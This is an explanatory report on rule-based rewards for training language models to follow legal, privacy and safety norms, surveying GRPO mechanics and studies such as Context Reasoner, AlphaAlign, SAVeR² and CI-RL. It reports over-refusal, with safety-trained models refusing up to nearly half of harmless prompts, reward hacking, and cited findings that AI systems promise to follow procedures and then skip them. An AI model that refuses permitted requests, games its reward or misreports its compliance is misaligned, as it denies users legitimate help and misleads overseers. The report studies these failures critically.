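# Rule-based rewards for training language models to reason in line with norms

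## Background: reinforcement learning, checkable rewards and norms

A rule-based reward is a score, computed from explicit rules, that developers use to train a language model. A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, giving each possible next token a probability. Reinforcement learning adjusts those probabilities by trial and error. The model produces outputs, each output gets a reward, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more probable. If the reward comes from a rule such as "the final answer must equal 42", nobody has to read the outputs to score them.

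The method became standard for mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. Researchers have since applied it to norms, meaning standards that require, forbid or permit something in given circumstances, such as a privacy statute, a safety policy or a company's refund procedure. Answers about norms are harder to score because they depend on more context. For example, whether a clinic may send a patient's record to an insurer depends on who is asking and why, which law applies, and whether the patient agreed. The program that awards the points has to obtain all of this information, and it can get it wrong.

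The word "policy" causes confusion throughout the literature because it can mean either the model in training, as in reinforcement-learning papers, or a document of rules written by a company or regulator. This report calls such a document a "written policy".

### One step of training

Before any reinforcement learning, developers usually train a model to imitate example answers. Reinforcement learning needs only prompts and a way to score the model's answers. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, described a run at the Chinese company DeepSeek that skipped imitation. Each training step used 32 questions, and the model wrote 16 complete answers to each, including its reasoning. Each such answer is called a rollout. A program scored every rollout, and the training algorithm compared the 16 scores for each question and adjusted the model's parameters to make the better rollouts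 more likely. After 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million rollouts, the model's average accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The comparison gives each rollout an advantage, a number that measures how much better it scored than the others in its group. Training then makes the rollout's tokens more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

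Most of these runs use an outcome reward, which depends only on the final answer or end state. Every token in the rollout then gets the same advantage, as *DeepSeekMath* (2024) explains. If a rollout contains a mistake partway through but still reaches the right answer, training reinforces the mistake along with everything else. Likewise, if a model reaches the correct legal verdict for a bad reason, training reinforces the bad reason. *DeepSeekMath* also tests a process reward, which scores the intermediate steps.

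Developers have two means of keeping the model from lurching. Clipping limits a single round of updates: with the usual setting of 0.2, a token that had probability 0.01 gains nothing more once it reaches 0.012. The other is a penalty for drift from a reference model, normally the model as it stood at the start. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a quantity that is zero when two models assign the same probabilities and grows as they come apart. Training therefore maximizes, roughly,

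(clipped gain from the advantages) − β × (KL divergence from the reference model)

where β sets how heavily drift counts.

Use of the KL penalty varies. Guo and colleagues set its weight, β, at 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, describe the penalty as part of the typical set-up. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, drops it on the ground that a model learning long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point anyway. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) also omits it. *DAPO*'s argument is reasonable for mathematics but weaker for norms, because a reward for following one company's procedures does not measure anything else the model already did well, and the penalty is the simplest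 way to protect those abilities.

### The group-relative advantage

The DeepSeek run used an algorithm called GRPO, group relative policy optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* had introduced a year earlier. Its predecessor PPO (proximal policy optimization) clips updates in the same way but estimates the advantage with the help of a second learned network, usually about as large as the model in training. GRPO does without the second network and takes the group itself as the yardstick. If r is the reward of one rollout, and mean and std are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group, the advantage is

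A = (r − mean) / std

If four rollouts receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5. Each reward is 0.5 away from the mean, so the standard deviation (the square root of the average squared distance) is also 0.5. The advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training makes the first and last rollouts more likely and the middle two less likely, with equal weight on each. If the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the one success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure gets about −0.58.

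Now suppose all four rollouts earn 1, or all four earn 0. Each reward equals the mean, every numerator is zero, and the rewards move no token's probability in either direction. Four equal rewards teach nothing. (The denominator is zero as well, so software adds a tiny constant to it; *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026) does this and also throws such groups away.)

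Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, made this exact. For right-or-wrong rewards, they proved, the update from one prompt is the contrast between its correct and incorrect rollouts, multiplied by the group's standard deviation. That multiplier peaks when the group splits evenly and vanishes when it is unanimous. If the model succeeds on a prompt with probability p, a group of G rollouts is unanimous with probability

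p^G + (1 − p)^G

If the model solves a prompt half the time, the chance that a group of eight answers is all correct or all wrong is under 1%. If it solves the prompt one time in twenty, the chance is 66%. Bay and Yearick put the average at 44% on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded solve rates, so nearly half of all groups of eight would be wasted. *DAPO* deals with this by sampling until the batch holds only groups with both correct and wrong answers. Adding this step to the rest of the DAPO recipe raised the AIME 2024 score from 42 to 50.

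The formula gives little training signal about norms that a model rarely breaks. If a model breaks a rule once in a thousand attempts, a group of eight attempts will contain a violation less than 1% of the time, and the remaining groups will have no violation to penalize. Developers would most like to train away rare, serious breaches, but ordinary sampling gives the least signal on them, so someone has to search for prompts that provoke them.

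Dividing by the standard deviation also cancels the scale of the reward. If a compliant rollout scores 1, the advantages are the same whether a violation scores 0 or −100. A larger penalty matters only when there are at least three possible scores, because their relative spacing then affects the advantages. The Dr. GRPO variant removes the division because dividing shifts weight towards prompts the model almost always or almost never solves.

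### Where the reward comes from

GRPO does not require rule-based rewards. *DeepSeekMath* used it with a learned reward model, a separate network that predicts how good an answer is. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, also relies on such a network, trained on people's preferences between answers.

In November 2024, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, replaced the reward model in the usual objective with a verification function, which gave 10 points if the output was verifiably correct and 0 otherwise. They named this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) and acknowledged that earlier work had done the same for mathematics alone. The program that decides whether an output satisfies the rule is called a checker, or often a "verifier" in papers.

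Half of the roughly 30,000 training prompts were mathematics problems with known answers. Each prompt in the other half combined an ordinary instruction with a constraint that a program can test, and each type of constraint had its own verification function. This second half is more relevant to norms, because a constraint on the form of an answer is a very small norm that a model can follow or break.

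The gains were modest. In the 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose from 84.3% to 87.6%, and the score on a test of exact instruction-following rose from 81.1 to 82.4. The average on six safety tests, which the reward did not cover, fell from 87.2 to 85.5. That drop is too small to support a strong conclusion, though the 70-billion-parameter model's average also fell, from 89.0 to 88.3. Lambert and colleagues also found that, with a weaker KL penalty, the model's average score across all tests tended to be lower the further it drifted.

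Two months later, *DeepSeek-R1* made this style of training famous. Its reward for reasoning tasks was an equally weighted sum of an accuracy reward and a format reward. For accuracy in mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, and a program compared it with the reference answer. For code, the program ran the model's solution against test cases. The format reward depended on whether the model enclosed its reasoning between two designated markers, so a response with a wrong answer could still earn it.

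Guo and colleagues chose programs over learned reward models because they had seen reward hacking with learned models in large runs. In reward hacking, the measured reward rises but performance on the intended goal does not. Learned reward models also need retraining, which takes a lot of computing power and complicates the pipeline.

The choice meant leaving out whatever a program could not check. Guo and colleagues excluded mathematical proofs for this reason. *DAPO* used a language model to rewrite questions so that a program could check the answers. Where an answer had the form (a + √b)/c, the rewritten question asked for the integer a + b + c. Questions about how a privacy statute applies cannot be converted in this way.

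Little of this was applied to norms at the time. For harmlessness, Guo and colleagues went back to a learned reward model, which they trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe under written guidelines. They also used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because they had found that longer exposure could lead to reward hacking. The only rule about conduct that a program enforced was to reason in a single language, and its reward was the share of words in the reasoning that belonged to the target language. This reward slightly reduced performance, but they kept it because people found the result more readable.

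"Rule-based reward" also has a broader meaning, which appeared in print first. In the narrow sense, a program computes the score. In the broad sense, the score may also be based on a language model's answers. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), from OpenAI, used the phrase for a reward in which a language model grades a response by answering fixed yes-or-no questions, such as whether it contains a short apology. A program applies its rule the same way every time but fails on cases its writer did not foresee, whereas a model can cope with unforeseen wording but has to interpret the question and may misread it. Developers still use both designs.

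### The parts of a norm

An invented company procedure serves as an example of a norm: a support agent must not refund an order more than 30 days after delivery, unless a supervisor has approved the refund. This norm binds support agents but not the supervisor. It applies when a refund is requested more than 30 days after delivery. Its mode is to forbid, while other norms require or permit. It has an exception for refunds that a supervisor has approved.

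A checker must include all of these parts. If its programmer forgets the exception, the checker gives no reward to an agent that made a properly approved refund. This is a false rejection, because the output complies with the norm. If the programmer counts the 30 days from a date that is too late, some late refunds earn full reward, which is a false acceptance. These errors cannot occur in quite the same way when checking a sum, because the reference answer already contains all the information the checker needs.

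Permissions are unusual because an agent breaks no rule by leaving them unused. If an agent may refund an order within 30 days, a reward that only counts violations gives the maximum score to a model that declines every refund request, even though that model is useless. To teach a permission, the reward has to credit using it, so somebody must decide when using it was right.

### Contextual integrity

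Contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, treats sharing information as appropriate when it fits the norms of the context in which the information flows. The theory does not judge sharing by whether the information is secret or whether its subject controls it. Nissenbaum's *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* describes these norms by five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the information type, and the transmission principle (the condition under which the information moves). In a talk, Nissenbaum (2013) listed consent, confidentiality and a warrant among the transmission principles.

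The social-research textbook *Bit by Bit*, in its section *6.6.3 Privacy*, has a medical example. Many people would not mind their doctor sharing their health records with another doctor, and would mind very much if the doctor sold the same records to a marketing company. Filled in, with plausible transmission principles, the two flows look like this:

| Parameter | Referral | Sale |
|---|---|---|
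| Sender | the patient's doctor | the patient's doctor |
| Recipient | another doctor | a marketing company |
| Subject | the patient | the patient |
| Information type | health records | health records |
| Transmission principle | in confidence, for treatment | for payment |

The two flows are identical in three of the five rows. A filter that looks for sensitive words would treat them alike because the records are the same. Changing only the information type can also make a proper flow improper. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, notes that a patient's physical condition belongs in a medical conversation but the patient's salary does not. Zimmer also quotes Nissenbaum as saying that some information is "allowable, expected, or even demanded" in its context. Like other norms, then, these can forbid, permit or require an action, and a model can breach them by withholding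 information.

The scheme appeals to people who build rewards because it turns a story into fields that a program can fill in. In *Context Reasoner*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2025) write it first as a sentence template, in which a sender transmits a subject's information to a recipient under a transmission principle, and then as a formula. In their version, a set of flows complies if, for each flow, at least one transmission principle in the context holds for its subject, sender, recipient and information type. Read literally, this means one satisfied principle is enough, so the principles themselves must contain any prohibitions or exceptions. The five parameters describe a flow, but a law, a custom or a written policy has to determine whether it is allowed. Hu and colleagues used the European Union's data protection regulation and AI Act and the American health-privacy law HIPAA.

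### What a reward can inspect

A reward for following a norm can be based on a verdict, a text, a trace of actions, or the reasons given. For example, an insurer might ask an AI assistant at a clinic for a patient's full record without the patient's consent.

The simplest reward depends only on the model's verdict about a case. Hu and colleagues had the model read a case and answer that the law permitted it, prohibited it or did not apply, and gave a reward of 1 for the correct answer and 0 otherwise. A reward on the text depends instead on which details of the record appear in the assistant's draft reply to the insurer. Lan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems*, trained models on what they disclose, using about 700 synthetic examples.

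If the assistant can take actions such as opening files and sending messages, the reward can be based on the trace, the ordered record of its tool calls with their arguments and results. A polite refusal to the insurer means little if the trace shows that the assistant had already attached the file. The assistant's reasons are in the text it writes before it decides. A reward based on that text can distinguish an assistant that declined because the consent form was missing from one that declines every request from an insurer.

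## Rewarding the correct verdict on a legal or safety case

The simplest way to reward a model for following a norm is to check its final answer, as with a mathematics problem. Developers collect cases with known verdicts. The model reasons about each case and ends with "prohibited", "permitted" or "not applicable", and a program gives a reward of 1 if that verdict matches the known one and 0 otherwise.

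*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) defines a verifiable reward as one from "a simple deterministic function instead of large models". Checking a verdict against a label fits that definition well. The check requires no legal knowledge, because whoever labelled the case has already made the legal judgment. Training then favours anything that predicts the labels, whether or not it is legal reasoning.

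### Context Reasoner

Hu and colleagues tried this design on 6,348 cases: 3,137 under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), 3,000 under the EU AI Act and 211 under HIPAA. The cases came from *PrivaCI-Bench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which collected them to test legal compliance. Hu and colleagues used four-fifths of the cases for training and the rest for testing.

The starting model was OpenThinker-7B, a small reasoning model. Its developers had taken a general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and trained it on 114,000 solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, most of them to mathematics problems. Hu and colleagues then trained it in two stages. First they put the legal cases to DeepSeek-R1, discarded responses that failed a check on relevance and verdict, and had OpenThinker-7B imitate the 5,080 that remained. In the second stage they ran PPO on the same cases with the 1-or-0 reward.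 The resulting model is Context Reasoner. Its accuracy on the test cases, in per cent, was as follows:

| Model | GDPR | HIPAA | AI Act | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 88.05 | 76.74 | 47.16 | 70.65 |
| OpenThinker-7B | 87.26 | 81.39 | 70.50 | 79.71 |
| After supervised training | 91.71 | 86.04 | 84.33 | 87.36 |
| After reinforcement learning | 92.19 | 88.37 | 84.33 | 88.29 |
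| DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) | 90.67 | 87.71 | 81.20 | 86.52 |

The finished model did slightly better than its teacher, which is almost a hundred times larger. Hu and colleagues report a gain of 17.64 points over Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in the preprint's abstract, and of 8.58 points over OpenThinker-7B in the conference version. Reinforcement learning, the stage that uses the reward, accounts for 0.93 points of the improvement.

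### Counting the cases

That last figure looks even smaller when the percentages are converted to cases. The test set is a fifth of the collection, or about 628 GDPR cases, 43 HIPAA cases and 600 AI Act cases. The supervised model got 576 GDPR cases right and the reinforcement-learned model got 579. On HIPAA the counts were 37 and 38, and on the AI Act both models got 506. In total, the reinforcement-learned model got four more verdicts right out of 1,271.

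Even if reinforcement learning corrected those four and introduced no new errors, that is weak evidence, because four tosses of a fair coin all land the same way one time in eight. The average also weights each law equally, so the single HIPAA case accounts for 0.78 of the 0.93 points. Supervised training, by comparison, added 113 correct verdicts, 83 of them on the AI Act.

Hu and colleagues repeated the procedure on six other models and reported the accuracies in an appendix. Converted into correct verdicts out of 1,271, the results are mixed:

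| Model | Supervised | After reinforcement learning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 888 | 858 | −30 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1,049 | 1,064 | +15 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1,103 | 1,091 | −12 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 945 | 1,001 | +56 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1,117 | 1,103 | −14 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,112 | 1,113 | +1 |
| OpenThinker-7B | 1,119 | 1,123 | +4 |

Only Qwen3-0.6B improved by a margin that is hard to attribute to chance, and three models got worse. This is likely because the first stage had already taught each model the correct answers to the same cases used in the second stage. Most rollouts therefore probably earned the full reward from the start, and a model learns very little when its rollouts all get the same reward.

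The reward can improve accuracy even without imitation. When Hu and colleagues skipped the imitation stage and applied PPO directly to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its AI Act accuracy rose by 20.34 points, to about 67.5%. OpenThinker-7B reached 84.33% with imitation followed by PPO. On this evidence, copying a stronger model's reasoning is the more effective way to use a labelled case, at least when a stronger model is available.

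### Tests the reward did not cover

Hu and colleagues also asked 5,844 multiple-choice questions about the information flows in the test cases, such as who the sender was. OpenThinker-7B averaged 60.69%, compared with 72.17% for the Qwen model it came from, so its training on mathematics and code seems to have made it worse at interpreting social situations. Supervised training on the legal cases brought the average back to 71.75%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 75.33%.

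This is better evidence for reinforcement learning than the verdicts are, since the model was never rewarded for answering these questions. But the gain is smaller than it looks, because more than half of it comes from HIPAA, where the reported percentages fit a set of only 155 questions. (The appendix assigns 155 questions to the GDPR and 2,937 to HIPAA, but the scores only make sense if those two headings are swapped.) If every question counts equally, reinforcement learning added about 1.7 points.

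The label reward did no visible damage to the model's general ability. On MMLU, a test of knowledge across 57 subjects, accuracy rose from 68.42% to 70.47% after supervised training and stayed there after PPO. The score on LegalBench, a collection of 162 legal reasoning tasks, rose from 63.54% to 69.67% after supervised training and to 72.52% after PPO. The second gain is puzzling because none of the four task categories that Hu and colleagues list moved by more than 0.4 points during PPO. Scores also rose on two tasks in Chinese law and on a test of truthfulness.

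### Cases that give the answer away

Of the 3,137 GDPR cases, 2,462 are labelled "prohibited", so a program that always gave that answer would score 78%. On the test cases it would score about 76%, going by *ContextLens* (2026), which lists a GDPR test set of the same size (628 cases) with 478 prohibited. Context Reasoner's 92.19% is well above 76%, which is a more sensible baseline than zero. The imbalance also affects training, because almost four in five GDPR cases reward the model for leaning towards "prohibited".

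A worse problem is that the label coincides with the type of text. Li and colleagues took the prohibited GDPR cases from court cases and enforcement records, and used technology companies' privacy policies and synthetic vignettes for the permitted ones. A model could therefore score well by telling a complaint from a corporate policy, without working out what the GDPR allows.

Some case descriptions also state the legal conclusion. In one that Hu and colleagues reproduce, a real estate company "collected personal data without a legal basis" and ignored a request for deletion, so anyone who reads the description knows the verdict. But an assistant at a clinic that receives a request for a patient's record has to work out for itself whether a legal basis exists.

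The AI Act cases avoid the first problem because their three labels are almost equally common. But they are all synthetic. Li and colleagues listed the paths through an online compliance questionnaire and had GPT-4o write a story for each. Because the training and test stories come from the same questionnaire, some of the gain of 83 correct verdicts on the AI Act may reflect knowledge of the questionnaire's branching questions. Three of the researchers checked a sample of 30 cases and agreed with about 97% of the labels, though they found that the stories lacked narrative coherence.

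The results are weaker on a balanced test. *Safety Compliance* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2025) used DeepSeek-V3.1 to write one permitted and one prohibited case for each chain of provisions in the two European laws, so always giving the same answer scores 50%. On these cases, an 8-billion-parameter Context Reasoner scored 57.24% for the AI Act and 62.85% for the GDPR. Qwen3-8B, which had no legal training, scored 56.41% and 65.42%.

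The new labels also have problems. DeepSeek-V3.1's verdicts on the cases it had generated matched their labels only 59% of the time for the AI Act and 64% for the GDPR, so many of the texts may not make the verdict clear. The comparison still counts against the first benchmark, because if training on its cases had taught much general knowledge of the two laws, some of that knowledge should have shown up in the results on the new cases.

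*Safety Compliance* also contains a second trial of the label reward, with GRPO this time. The reward is

R = format × (match + 1/9)

where format and match are each 1 or 0. A correct verdict in the required layout earns 10/9, a wrong verdict in the right layout earns 1/9, and bad layout earns nothing whatever the verdict. After supervised training the model scored 63.66% on the AI Act and 75.69% on the GDPR; GRPO raised this to 66.86% and 77.27%. That is 35 more correct verdicts out of 1,348, a better return than PPO gave OpenThinker-7B. Here too, one model wrote the training and test cases, so its habits of writing could account for part of the improvement.

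### What a correct label leaves unchecked

A label-match reward depends only on the one-word verdict. Context Reasoner's answer on the real estate case cites Articles 6, 17 and 26 of the GDPR, but it would have earned the same reward for citing three irrelevant articles. Finding the right provision is part of the task, since Li and colleagues found that models reached more correct verdicts when the prompt supplied the applicable rules. *Code-as-Auditor* (2026) evaluates compliance reasoning article by article, partly on PrivaCI-Bench cases. A reward could also be based on individual articles, but someone would first have to record which articles govern each case.

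The reward also doesn't depend on the model's account of the facts. Hu and colleagues reproduce two responses about the real estate company, one giving a verdict and one answering a question about the sender. The first names "Other Entities" as the recipient of the data, and the second says there is none. The recipient is one of contextual integrity's five parameters, but the verdict reward would be the same with either reading.

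A correct verdict is also little evidence of how a model will act. A model may classify a disclosure as prohibited when asked and still make that disclosure when a user wants the file sent. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) describes thirteen experiments on AI systems that promise to follow a procedure and then skip it. Compliance was 97% for keeping an audit trail and 4% for a privacy-first procedure, and human readers could not reliably tell from the text alone whether a system had complied. The paper attributes this to training on human feedback, which scores what a model writes without observing the process. Verdict rewards have the same limitation, although the experiments do not show how large the gap between words and actions would be in a model like Context Reasoner.

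### Refusal as the verdict

Safety training can also reward a model for matching a label. Each prompt is labelled harmful or harmless, and the model gives its verdict by refusing or answering. *AlphaAlign* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses about the simplest reward of this kind. The model first reasons about safety and then answers. A program detects refusals by comparing the answer with a list of phrases such as "Sorry, I can't comply". The model receives a fixed reward r for refusing a harmful prompt, −r for refusing a harmless one, and zero for answering either. It also receives a small reward for following the required format.

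The penalty on refusing harmless prompts is essential, and how well it works depends on the mix of prompts. If a share h of the training prompts is harmful, a model that refuses everything earns on average

r × h − r × (1 − h) = r × (2h − 1)

With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, blanket refusal earns an average reward of zero, the same as answering everything. If 80% of prompts are harmful, blanket refusal earns 0.6r, three-quarters of the 0.8r earned by perfect discrimination. To shift this balance, Zhang and colleagues add a bonus on harmless prompts for answers that a learned reward model rates above the group's average, so the complete reward is only partly rule-based.

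Fewer than 200 training steps cut the success rate of PAIR, an automated attack that disguises harmful requests, from 44.42% to 0.19% on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The share of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts that the model handled properly fell from 96.31% to 93.14%. That share rose from about 89% to 91% for two 3-billion-parameter models, but one of them, from the Llama family, lost 8.3 points on grade-school mathematics, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the method preserves general ability. The attack figures may slightly overstate the method's effect, since the evaluation began with the same kind of phrase matching as the reward.

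Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, later ran AlphaAlign on reasoning models and scored answers and reasoning separately. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the safety score for answers rose from 85.12 to 97.12, while the score for reasoning fell from 38.38 to 15.12. The two scores also moved in opposite directions for a 7-billion-parameter model. This is what one would expect from a reward that doesn't depend on the reasoning, though the results call for some caution because Sun and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method.

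Their own method has GPT-4o grade four things: whether the reasoning assesses safety, whether the whole output is free of harmful content, whether reasoning and answer agree, and whether the answer is useful. They call these rewards verifiable, though under Wang and colleagues' definition they are not. The study is most useful for its figures on over-refusal, meaning the refusal of harmless requests. The table compares their model with its starting point and with two models that other researchers had trained by imitation, STAR-1 and SafeChain:

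| Training | Safe on harmful prompts | Refused harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None (distilled DeepSeek-R1 model) | 51.68% | 4.67% |
| SafeChain | 59.32% | 2.00% |
| STAR-1 | 94.26% | 35.00% |
| SAVeR², safety rewards only | 98.99% | 47.67% |
| SAVeR², harmless prompts rewarded too | 96.05% | 22.33% |

With safety rewards alone, the model became almost perfectly safe but refused nearly half of the harmless prompts. Adding rewards for good answers to harmless prompts halved these refusals and lowered safety by about three points. The final refusal rate was still almost five times the original. It was also uneven. The model still refused 39% of the test prompts from FalseReject, the collection that supplied the harmless training prompts, compared with 8% before any safety training.

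*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports similar results from comparing refusals of harmful and harmless requests across several model families. SafeChain again refused few harmless requests but gave little protection against harmful ones, while a method called R2D blocked most harmful requests but also many harmless ones. The paper's own method struck a better balance but still refused too many harmless requests in some settings.

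Safety results are hard to interpret without a measure of how often a model refuses harmless questions. Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025), in *Beyond SFT*, argue that reinforcement learning makes reasoning models safer than imitation does and better preserves their mathematical ability. In an initial comparison on a 7-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning improved both safety and competition mathematics, while imitation improved safety and left mathematics roughly unchanged. One of their two safety benchmarks counts a higher refusal rate as safer, and the other consists of adversarial questions. The remaining benchmarks are mathematics and science problems that give a model no reason to refuse. A model that had learned to refuse every question about medicines or locks could therefore do well on all of them.

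## Rewarding what a model discloses and withholds

Shao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PrivacyLens*, used 493 privacy norms to measure the gap between how models judge privacy questions and how they act. GPT-4 did well when asked whether sharing the information was acceptable, but when it had to write the email or message, it leaked sensitive information in 25.68% of cases, even with a prompt telling it to protect privacy. A reward for privacy is therefore more informative if it depends on the text the model sends rather than on its answers about what is acceptable.

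*Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (Lan, Inan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a reward of this kind in a method called CI-RL. A program searches the model's message for keywords, giving credit for details the task needs and deducting it for details the context rules out.

### From a seed to a list of keywords

GPT-4 generated the training data in three stages, which Lan describes in detail. Each example started as a seed that combined a medium (email or chat), a domain such as healthcare or hospitality, and one of three transmission principles: confidentiality, consent, or proportionality (sharing no more than the task needs). GPT-4 expanded each seed into several vignettes. Each vignette stated the user's task, named the sender, recipient and subject, and listed which types of information the task required and which the principle restricted. Finally,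 GPT-4 turned the vignettes into 729 examples with names, numbers and sometimes old conversations.

In one example, Sophia Morgan wants her assistant to message a restaurant manager and book a table for a private event. The assistant receives her name, the date and the number of guests, mixed in with a bank reference, a note about her diabetes and some past chats. The items have neutral labels, so nothing is marked "personal" or "unrelated". A separate annotation, hidden from the model, classifies each item as required or restricted and gives a keyword for it. "Sophia" and "14" are required, and "Bank_Ref#722FHA" is restricted.

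GPT-4 had instructions to choose words so distinctive that nobody could pass on the information without using them. The method depends on this assumption because the checker searches for these words and counts a match as disclosure.

The training prompt tells the model to first consider whether each detail is necessary, helpful, optional or inappropriate, then write the message in a marked answer section. The checker searches only that section, so the model can reason about Sophia's diabetes without losing credit.

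### Computing the reward

An answer in the wrong format earns −1. Any other answer earns

R = (required keywords present / all required keywords) − (restricted keywords present / all restricted keywords)

The median example has three required keywords and two restricted ones, which gives these scores:

| Answer | Required share | Restricted share | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| All required details, no leak | 3/3 | 0/2 | 1 |
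| One required detail missing, no leak | 2/3 | 0/2 | 0.67 |
| All required details, one leak | 3/3 | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| Everything shared | 3/3 | 2/2 | 0 |
| Nothing shared | 0/3 | 0/2 | 0 |
| All required details, one leak in paraphrase | 3/3 | 0/2 | 1 |

Sharing everything and sharing nothing both score 0, so the model gains from neither. A reward that only counted leaks would favour sharing nothing. Scoring both at 0 is a strength because models easily fall into both habits. Schneier on Security's *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a study in which privacy-conscious prompts made models share everything or nothing instead of deciding case by case.

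The penalty for a leak is the same however sensitive the detail is, whether it's a diagnosis or a bank reference. Each leak loses half a point here because there are two restricted items, and it would lose a full point if there were only one.

A single number also doesn't show which mistake the model made. If every rollout for a prompt shares either everything or nothing, all the rewards are 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. *It Takes Two* (2026) argues against combining the two goals in one score and proposes separate training signals. The model first explains why each detail may or may not be shared. It then serves as a teacher for completeness when its prompt includes the explanations for permitted details, and as a teacher for discretion when its prompt includes those for restricted details. Training moves the model's token probabilities towards those of both teachers. *It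 Takes Two* reports better results than CI-RL, using the same examples. But the model only justifies the decisions in GPT-4's lists, so any mistakes in those lists remain.

### Results on the keyword test

Lan held back 73 examples for testing and used three strict measures. Utility is the share of answers with every required keyword, integrity is the share with no restricted keyword, and an answer is complete if it meets both conditions. The table gives each score in per cent before and after training:

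| Model | Utility | Integrity | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35.9 → 43.7 | 37.5 → 59.4 | 4.7 → 26.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.1 → 51.6 | 31.2 → 57.8 | 12.5 → 28.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.5 → 67.2 | 46.9 → 75.0 | 29.7 → 48.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.2 → 64.1 | 51.6 → 78.1 | 37.5 → 50.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 67.3 → 82.8 | 38.8 → 89.1 | 24.5 → 73.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.3 → 79.7 | 61.9 → 79.7 | 38.1 → 62.5 |
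| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.8 → 65.6 | 35.9 → 68.7 | 20.3 → 45.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 73.4 → 60.1 | 29.7 → 75.0 | 18.7 → 46.9 |

Integrity rose by at least 17 points in every model, far more than the label reward in the previous section achieved after imitation. The trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen model also beat the untrained 14-billion-parameter one.

Utility fell in three models. Nearly all the percentages fit counts out of 64, so the fall was one answer for Qwen2.5-3B and two for Qwen2.5-14B, which could easily be chance. For R1-Distill-Qwen-14B it was eight or nine answers, and some of that model's gain in integrity probably came from saying less. (The scores of the untrained Mistral and Llama models fit counts out of 49 and 42. Lan may have dropped their badly formatted answers, in which case the gains of those two models are less certain.)

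The last two models in the table are reasoning models, which DeepSeek made by training Llama and Qwen models on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Both did worse than their ordinary counterparts, but the evidence comes mainly from the Llama pair, since the two 14-billion-parameter Qwen models differed by only two complete answers. Lan suspects that training in science and code reduced the reasoning models' broader knowledge. OpenThinker-7B, which also learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, had a similar weakness in understanding social situations.

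In one sample from the training run, the task was to tell the user's family about a friend's new job. The friend's details included a salary and a complaint about long hours in the previous job. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B left out the salary but mentioned the complaint. After 2,400 steps it left out both, although it still classed the complaint as "optional" in its reasoning.

### PrivacyLens

These scores use the same kind of keyword search as the reward, so a model that had only learned to paraphrase would do well on them. PrivacyLens is a better test. Shao and colleagues collected its norms from American privacy rules, crowdworkers and research on vulnerable groups, and kept only those where at least two of three annotators considered the case sensitive. They expanded each norm into a short story and then into a simulated trace of an agent reading calendars, emails and notes. The model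 under test writes the final action, such as an email. A language model then judges whether the recipient could infer any sensitive item from it, so rewording a secret should not help.

The traces are much longer than Lan's training examples and involve tools, which the training did not cover. Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* compares each model's results with no special prompt, with the prompt that asks it to reason about privacy, and after CI-RL. A grader scores helpfulness from 0 to 3.

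| Model | Leakage: base | Prompt | CI-RL | Helpfulness: base | Prompt | CI-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 47.9% | 28.8% | 31.1% | 1.78 | 1.17 | 1.84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.3% | 44.8% | 33.7% | 1.99 | 2.13 | 2.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.2% | 21.3% | 18.5% | 1.05 | 1.29 | 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 52.9% | 42.8% | 33.9% | 2.37 | 2.27 | 2.30 |

For the two Qwen models, training cut leakage by about ten points more than the prompt did and left helpfulness almost unchanged. With the prompt alone, Mistral-7B leaked little but became much less helpful. Training restored its helpfulness but slightly increased leakage. Training did not reduce leakage in Llama-3.1-8B, which was already low because the model seldom did the task well. Among its helpful actions alone, however, leakage fell from 38.9% to 29.4% in Lan's figures.

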